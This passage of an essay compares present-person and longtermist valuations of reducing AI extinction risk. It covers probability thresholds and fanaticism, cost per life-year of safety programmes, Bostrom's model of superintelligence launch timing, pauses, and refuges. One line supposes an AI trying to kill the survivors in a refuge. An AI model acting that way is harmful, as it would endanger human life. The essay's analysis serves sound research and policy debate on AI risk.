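To measure the problem, he imagines ranking each option's possible results from worst to best, cutting off an equal slice of probability at each end, and comparing what is left. The smaller the slice needed to change the decision, the more the decision depends on remote possibilities. He says that on pessimistic assumptions, a slice of about one in 10¹⁸ or less might be enough to change it. If $1 million lowers the risk by one in ten million and the favourable assumptions are each more likely than not, the slice might have to be one in 100 million or larger.

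The government programme that cuts AI risk by 0.1 percentage points is far from these extremes. With a 10% credence in lasting safety, it has a one-in-10,000 chance of replacing extinction with a long, safe future. With a one-in-a-billion credence, the chance is one in a trillion. The charge of fanaticism is therefore weak against Rendall's version of the argument and strong against Bentham's Bulldog's. His larger population is 2 to the power of a quadrillion, a number with about 300 trillion digits. Multiplying it by one in a trillion removes only twelve digits, and the result would still be enormous for any probability that a person could write out in full.

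Thorstad calls the approach in his book manuscript "shedding zeroes". Each objection to longtermism may remove only one or two orders of magnitude, but several together could remove enough to undermine it. At a 10% credence in a risk of 0.01%, three further tenfold reductions would shrink the long future's contribution from 2,500 to 2.5, less than the 12.5 from a constant 20% risk. Such reductions could seriously weaken arguments that rely on ratios in the thousands. They would barely weaken arguments that rely on 10⁴⁸ lives, but those arguments also raise the greatest worry about fanaticism.

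### Rules that give small chances less weight

One way to avoid fanaticism is to ignore probabilities below some threshold. Thorstad cites three proposed thresholds: about one in 100,000 from the Marquis de Condorcet, one in a million from the mathematician Émile Borel, and 5 in 10¹⁶ from the philosopher Bradley Monton. He also quotes Greaves and MacAskill, who think it plausible that $1 billion of well-aimed spending has at least a one-in-100,000 chance of averting an AI catastrophe. They add that nobody calls it fanatical to wear a helmet on a 35-mile bicycle ride, even though the ride carries a one-in-a-million risk of death.

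A programme leads to lasting safety only if it averts extinction and risk then falls, so we multiply the two probabilities. For each threshold, the table gives the minimum credence that risk will fall; any lower credence would exclude lasting safety from the calculation. The last row uses the price of risk reduction implied by Shulman and Thornley's package.

| Programme | Chance of averting extinction | Condorcet | Borel | Monton |
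|---|---|---|---|---|
| Government programme | 1 in 1,000 | 1% | 0.1% | 1 in 2 trillion |
| $1 billion (Greaves and MacAskill) | 1 in 100,000 | 100% | 10% | 1 in 20 billion |
| $1 million (Shulman and Thornley's price) | 1 in 400 million | Ignores the programme | Ignores the programme | 1 in 5 million |

Below these credences, the gap ratio returns to roughly 12.5. For the government programme, a 10% credence passes all three thresholds and a one-in-a-billion credence passes only Monton's. With $1 billion, even a 5% credence fails Borel's. In the last row, the higher thresholds also exclude the benefit to living people, so they give no reason to prefer one valuation to the other.

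A less abrupt rule gives small chances of a large gain less weight than their probability. Tarsney states his own test using one such theory, risk-weighted expected utility, which the philosopher Lara Buchak has defended. Suppose a cautious person squares the probability of doing better than the constant-risk case. A 1% credence that risk will fall to 0.01% is then weighted as 0.01%, and the ratio drops from 262 to 15. A 10% credence is weighted as 1%, which gives a ratio of about 260, and a 50% credence still gives 6,300. This much caution restores convergence only for people who think a fall in risk is very unlikely, not merely doubtful.

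It also matters whether a threshold applies to the effects of a programme, as in the table, or to the possible histories of the world. If total risk is 20% this century and the credence in a later fall is 1%, humanity has a 0.8% chance of reaching lasting safety, and the government programme raises this to 0.801%. Ignoring the best one-in-a-million share of histories lowers both figures equally, so the gain remains. The rule would remove the gain only if it ignored a chance of about 0.8%, which is far above any of the three thresholds.

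If we apply the threshold to effects, a thousand projects that each lower AI risk by one in two million would count for nothing under Borel's rule, although together they lower it by one in 2,000. Applying the threshold to histories avoids this problem, but then a 1% credence is enough to keep the expected gap ratio near 260.

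## Do the two valuations recommend the same decisions?

If every option only lowers the chance of extinction in the next few decades, the present-person and longtermist valuations rank the options in the same order, because multiplying every value by the same number, whether 12.5 or 25,000, doesn't change their order. The gap ratio can change a decision when the money could go to something else, such as malaria nets. The valuations can also disagree when the options help present and future people in different proportions, as with launch dates for a powerful AI or shelters for a few survivors.

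### What $400 billion buys

Suppose a programme costs $400 billion, like Shulman and Thornley's package, and cuts extinction risk by 0.1 percentage points. (Their estimate of the risk reduction was for catastrophes that kill at least 5 billion people, so this is a simplification.) People alive today worldwide would gain an expected 320 million life-years, at $1,250 each. If we also count future people and later risk stays at 20% per century, the expected gain is 4 billion life-years, at $100 each. If risk instead falls to 0.01% per century after this one, the expected gain is 8 trillion life-years, at 5 cents each.

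Rich governments pay far more than any of these prices. American health analysts often use a limit of $50,000 per year of healthy life, and Britain's National Institute for Health and Care Excellence uses £20,000 to £30,000. Shulman and Thornley think such limits are too low. The American one dates from the mid-1990s, and adjusting it for inflation and growth since then would raise it above $100,000. Even at $50,000, the programme's benefits to people alive today are worth 40 times its cost.

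The result is closer for the United States acting alone, because the benefit to Americans justifies the cost at a limit of $100,000 per life-year but not at $50,000.

A donor who can choose any cause has a stricter standard, because the programme must compete with the best global health charities. Thorstad's benchmark for those is about $100 per life-year. If only living people count, the charities do 12.5 times as much good per dollar as the programme. If future people count too, the two do equal good per dollar if risk stays at 20%, and the programme does 2,000 times as much if risk falls to 0.01%. Even a 1% credence in that fall lowers the programme's expected cost to about $5 per life-year. The choice of valuation therefore changes the donor's decision, but not the decision of a group of governments sharing the cost.

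The benchmark counts only the years gained by the people the charities save. If each life saved also made every later generation slightly larger, as in Alexandrie and Eden's model, the charities' longtermist value would rise too, and the programme could lose its advantage.

### How much must $1 billion achieve?

Spending $1 billion has to save 10 million life-years to match the charities, but only 20,000 to meet a government limit of $50,000 per life-year. The table converts each total into the smallest cut in extinction risk that would achieve it.

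| Who counts | Cost per life-year of the $400 billion programme | Cut needed to match the charities | Cut needed at $50,000 per life-year |
|---|---|---|---|
| Living people | $1,250 | 1 in 32,000 | 1 in 16 million |
| Everyone, later risk 20% | $100 | 1 in 400,000 | 1 in 200 million |
| Everyone, later risk 1% | $5 | 1 in 8 million | 1 in 4 billion |
| Everyone, later risk 0.01% | $0.05 | 1 in 800 million | 1 in 400 billion |

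The programme cuts extinction risk by 1 in 400,000 per $1 billion. Greaves and MacAskill thought that $1 billion of well-aimed spending on AI could cut it by at least 1 in 100,000. At 1 in 100,000, AI safety does four times as much good per dollar as the charities if everyone counts and risk stays at 20%, but only a third as much if only living people count. If $1 billion cut the risk by 1 in 10,000, AI safety would beat the charities on either valuation. For a donor who expects risk to stay high, better evidence about what safety work achieves could therefore matter as much as the moral question of who counts.

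Applying governments' limits on spending per life-year to future life-years produces absurdly large budgets. At $50,000 per life-year, cutting extinction risk by 0.1 percentage points would be worth $200 trillion, more than six years of US GDP, even if background risk stayed at 20%. Shulman and Thornley advise longtermists not to make this argument to governments, because most citizens would not accept the spending.

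### Surgery or Russian roulette?

Making AI safer can also delay its launch. Developers who can build a superintelligence, an AI far more capable than any human, could launch it at once or wait while researchers make it safer. Bostrom's 2026 paper examines this choice from the standpoint of people alive today. Other writers have compared building such a system to Russian roulette, but Bostrom compares it to risky heart surgery, because a patient who refuses the operation will still die of the disease.

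He assumes that people have 40 years left without superintelligence and 1,400 years with it, if it cures ageing. If launching it has a probability *x* of killing everyone, an immediate launch gives people longer lives on average than never launching when

(1 − *x*) × 1,400 > 40,

or when *x* is below about 97%. The limit depends on the promise of very long lives. If superintelligence raised life expectancy only from 40 years to 60, it would be 33%.

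Bostrom's next model adds the option of launching later. The danger of launching falls by a fixed proportion each year as safety research advances, while people continue to die at a rate of 2.5% a year (1/40). The table gives some of the delays he calculates, with the result at a 3% yearly discount rate in brackets where it differs.

| Yearly fall in launch risk | Initial risk 5% | 20% | 50% | 80% |
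|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | No delay | No delay | No delay (never launch) | No delay (never launch) |
| 1% | No delay | No delay | No delay (29 years) | 14 years (76 years) |
| 10% | No delay | 8 months (2.6 years) | 9.4 years (11.3 years) | 13.8 years (15.8 years) |
| 50% | 7 months (7.5 months) | 2.6 years | 3.9 years | 4.6 years |
| 90% | 8 months | 1.3 years | 1.7 years | 1.9 years |

Waiting isn't worthwhile when progress is very slow, unless the initial risk is extremely high, and very fast progress soon makes the risk low enough to launch. The longest delays mostly occur at intermediate speeds. Discounting usually lengthens delays because it shrinks the value of the extra centuries much more than the value of the next few decades. But if life after the launch is also much better, impatient people want it sooner. With life twice as good and a 3% discount rate, the 2.6-year delay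 in the third row disappears.

### Why humanity can wait longer

The same reasoning applies to humanity as a whole, but with a different yearly risk. Bostrom cites a 2021 model by Damon Binder, who weighed the one-time risk of launching a superintelligence against the background risk of extinction while humanity waits. Binder assumed that a successful launch would end the background risk. Waiting is then better as long as the chance that a launch would succeed grows proportionally faster than the background risk reduces humanity's chance of surviving until launch.

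Suppose the launch risk is 20% and falls by a tenth each year. After a year's wait it is 18%, and the chance of success has risen from 80% to 82%, a relative gain of 2.5%. A living person with 40 years left has about a 2.5% chance of dying during that year, so waiting roughly breaks even for such people. Humanity's chance of going extinct in the same year is only about 0.2%, if background risk is 20% per century. Humanity should therefore keep waiting until the launch risk is around 2%, when another year would raise the chance of success only from 98% to 98.2%.

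Rearranging Bostrom's solution gives one formula for both cases. If *a* is the yearly danger before the launch, *b* the yearly danger after it, and *k* the continuous rate at which launch risk falls, the best time to launch is when that risk has dropped to

(*a* − *b*) / (*a* + *k*).

For living people, *a* is 1/40 and *b* is 1/1,400. For humanity, *a* is 0.00223 and *b* is one in a million if extinction risk falls to 0.01% per century. The table starts from a launch risk of 20%.

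| Yearly fall in launch risk | Living people's best delay | Risk at that launch | Humanity's best delay | Risk at that launch |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | None | 20% | 9.6 years | 18% |
| 10% | 8 months | 18.6% | 21.5 years | 2.1% |
| 50% | 2.6 years | 3.4% | 6 years | 0.3% |
| 90% | 1.3 years | 1% | 2.3 years | 0.1% |

In the second row, the longer delay raises humanity's chance of reaching a safe future from 81% to 93%. That gain of 12 percentage points is about 120 times the gain from the $400 billion programme. But about 42% of people alive today would die before the launch, and the average life expectancy of living people would fall from 1,120 years to about 820. So a disagreement about timing can have much higher stakes than one about spending.

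The size of the fall in extinction risk after the launch largely determines the gap ratio but hardly affects the best launch date. If the risk falls to 1% per century instead of 0.01%, humanity's best delay rises only from 21.5 years to 22. But if the launch leaves the risk at 20%, *a* equals *b* and humanity should wait for as long as safety keeps improving, at least if the population and quality of life stay the same. If life after the launch were twice as good, the acceptable launch risk would be about 1%.

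The two valuations can be similar and still lead to different decisions. When people can live for 1,400 years and extinction risk stays at 20% per century, the gap ratio for averting extinction is only about 1.3. Yet launching after eight months would be best for living people, while waiting indefinitely might be best for humanity as a whole. With a constant population, longer lives add nothing to the longtermist total, so they give only living people a reason to hurry.

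The case for launching soon also depends on AI extending lives. Under the second row's assumptions, if a successful launch raised life expectancy only to 60 years, living people would do best to wait almost eleven years and accept a 6.4% launch risk. If it raised life expectancy to the full 1,400 years, the acceptable risk would vary with age. Someone with 10 years left should accept a 48% risk, and someone with 60 years left should accept 13%, which is still six times as much as humanity should accept.

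### When a pause helps

Both valuations favour using a pause to improve protection. In *Risk Ceilings and Development Deadlines*, Gan (2026) treats operating an AI system as a state risk and advancing to a stronger one as a transition risk. A pause suspends the transition risk, but the state risk continues, so the extra time is valuable only if researchers use it to improve protection.

In Gan's scenario, putting all of a laboratory's computing power into safety research halves the danger about every three months, a reduction of roughly 94% a year. At that speed, the delays recommended by the two valuations differ by only about a year when the launch risk starts at 20%. The scenario also limits the delay to 12 months, because a rival could then catch up. With that limit, the valuations for living people and for humanity would both recommend using all the available time.

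Gan finds that a laboratory could do safety research first and development afterwards. Because its computing power keeps growing, a laboratory that started development a year late could follow its original development schedule with an eighth of its computers instead of half. One version of this plan lowers the risk of catastrophe from 75% to 8%, while customers lose 13% of the value of five years' services. These figures are based on forecasters' judgments, and nobody has measured how much a month of research improves safety.

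Both valuations recommend a late pause, but they disagree about when to end it. Bostrom expects safety to improve fastest just after developers have a system that is ready to launch, because researchers can then test that system and use it to help them. He sums up his advice as "swift to harbor, slow to berth". In one scenario, the system arrives in ten years, and safety improves by 5% a year until then and at a rate of 70% a year during the first few months of a pause. If the risk starts at 20% today, the best pause for living people is 3.6 months, after allowing for discounting, a better life after the launch and some aversion to risk. Applying Binder's rule to the same rates of progress gives a pause of 6.3 years for humanity.

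A pause could also backfire. Bostrom worries that development might move to less scrupulous companies or secret military projects, that computing power might build up and cause a sudden jump afterwards, or that a short moratorium might become permanent. A permanent ban would be bad on either valuation if AI is the only way to lower background risk.

### Objections to Bostrom's paper

The mathematician Haggstrom objects in *Full speed ahead!* that Bostrom's paper leaves out future people and much of what living people want. Many would refuse a large risk of human extinction even for the chance of a thousand-year life. He thinks at least a solid majority of the world's population should consent before anyone launches a superintelligence, and he criticises Bostrom for not mentioning consent.

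Replying to similar objections under an online version of the paper, Bostrom said that he does not consider the present-person standpoint correct all things considered, but sees it as one part of a more complicated view. He thinks it is useful to work out what each part implies. He also argued that analysing a risky operation does not take the decision away from the patient. That is a fair defence of the calculation, but the surgery analogy is still weak because a failed operation does not normally endanger the patient's descendants.

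Another commenter compared taking a gamble at the 97% limit with a plan to kill 97% of humanity so that the rest could live for 1,400 years. The simple model treats the two as equally good. Most people would find the plan monstrous, and anyone who cares even slightly about future generations should think the gamble is worse, because the plan is sure to leave survivors. Bostrom answered that 97% is only the point at which average life expectancy stops rising, and that he never meant it as an acceptable risk. He added that deliberately killing people may differ morally from allowing a technology to go ahead, even if the numbers match.

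Even a small concern for future people can greatly lengthen the recommended delay before launch. One commenter reran Bostrom's model on the assumption that living people would give up 10% of their life expectancy for later generations. With an initial risk of 20% and safety improving by 10% a year, the delay rose from eight months to 11 years. The average person loses fairly little by waiting, because so much of their expected lifespan comes after the launch, but nearly all of the loss falls on the people who die during those 11 years.

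Other critics asked why the paper never estimates the chance of curing ageing without superintelligence. Bostrom does say that if age-related decline were about to drop by 90%, a 50-year delay would harm living people less than a ten-year delay would now. He replied to the critics that progress on longevity has been slow, and that speeding it up would be a good way to make a longer delay worthwhile. Faster progress would bring the two valuations closer on timing, because living people would lose less by waiting.

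### Refuges

Shelters designed to preserve a few survivors, which Shulman and Thornley call "pure longtermist goods", produce an even wider disagreement.

Suppose a refuge costs $1 billion, holds 1,000 people, and has a one-in-a-thousand chance of being the only place where anyone survives a catastrophe. Its occupants gain an expected 40 life-years in total (1,000 people × 40 years × 1/1,000). Each life-year therefore costs $25 million, far more than any government's limit.

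For future people the refuge could be a bargain. If the survivors needed five centuries to rebuild and faced a 20% risk of extinction in each, they would have a 33% chance of succeeding. The future after that would be worth 4*v*, or four centuries at today's population. Even if we count nothing for the rebuilding period, the refuge would save an expected 1 billion life-years at about a dollar each. Its gap ratio would be about 26 million, compared with 12.5 for a programme that prevents the catastrophe. High background risk brings the two valuations closer only for measures that save the people alive now as well as their descendants.

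The example assumes that the refuge works. A sealed colony might survive a pandemic or a nuclear winter, but an AI trying to kill the occupants could search for them.

Ord rejects Shulman and Thornley's view that a longtermist government would impose extreme sacrifices. A person can value future lives as much as present ones and still believe in limits on what a government may take from people living now, just as someone can value foreigners equally without demanding that their country give away everything it has. He also thinks that many people who reject longtermism would find it especially bad to be the generation that ends a chain of 10,000. Such people might support refuges without counting future life-years.

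Ord's long-term target is to spend about 1% of world output a year on protecting humanity's future. If the United States spent the same share of its GDP, it would pay about $310 billion a year, nearly eight times the yearly cost of Shulman and Thornley's package. That is a large increase, but hardly the ruinous sacrifice they describe. They replied that they were criticising only the argument from the enormous number of future lives, and that the more moderate arguments do not specify how much risk reduction a government should demand for each $1 billion. Cost-benefit analysis does set such a standard, but the refuge in the example would not meet it.
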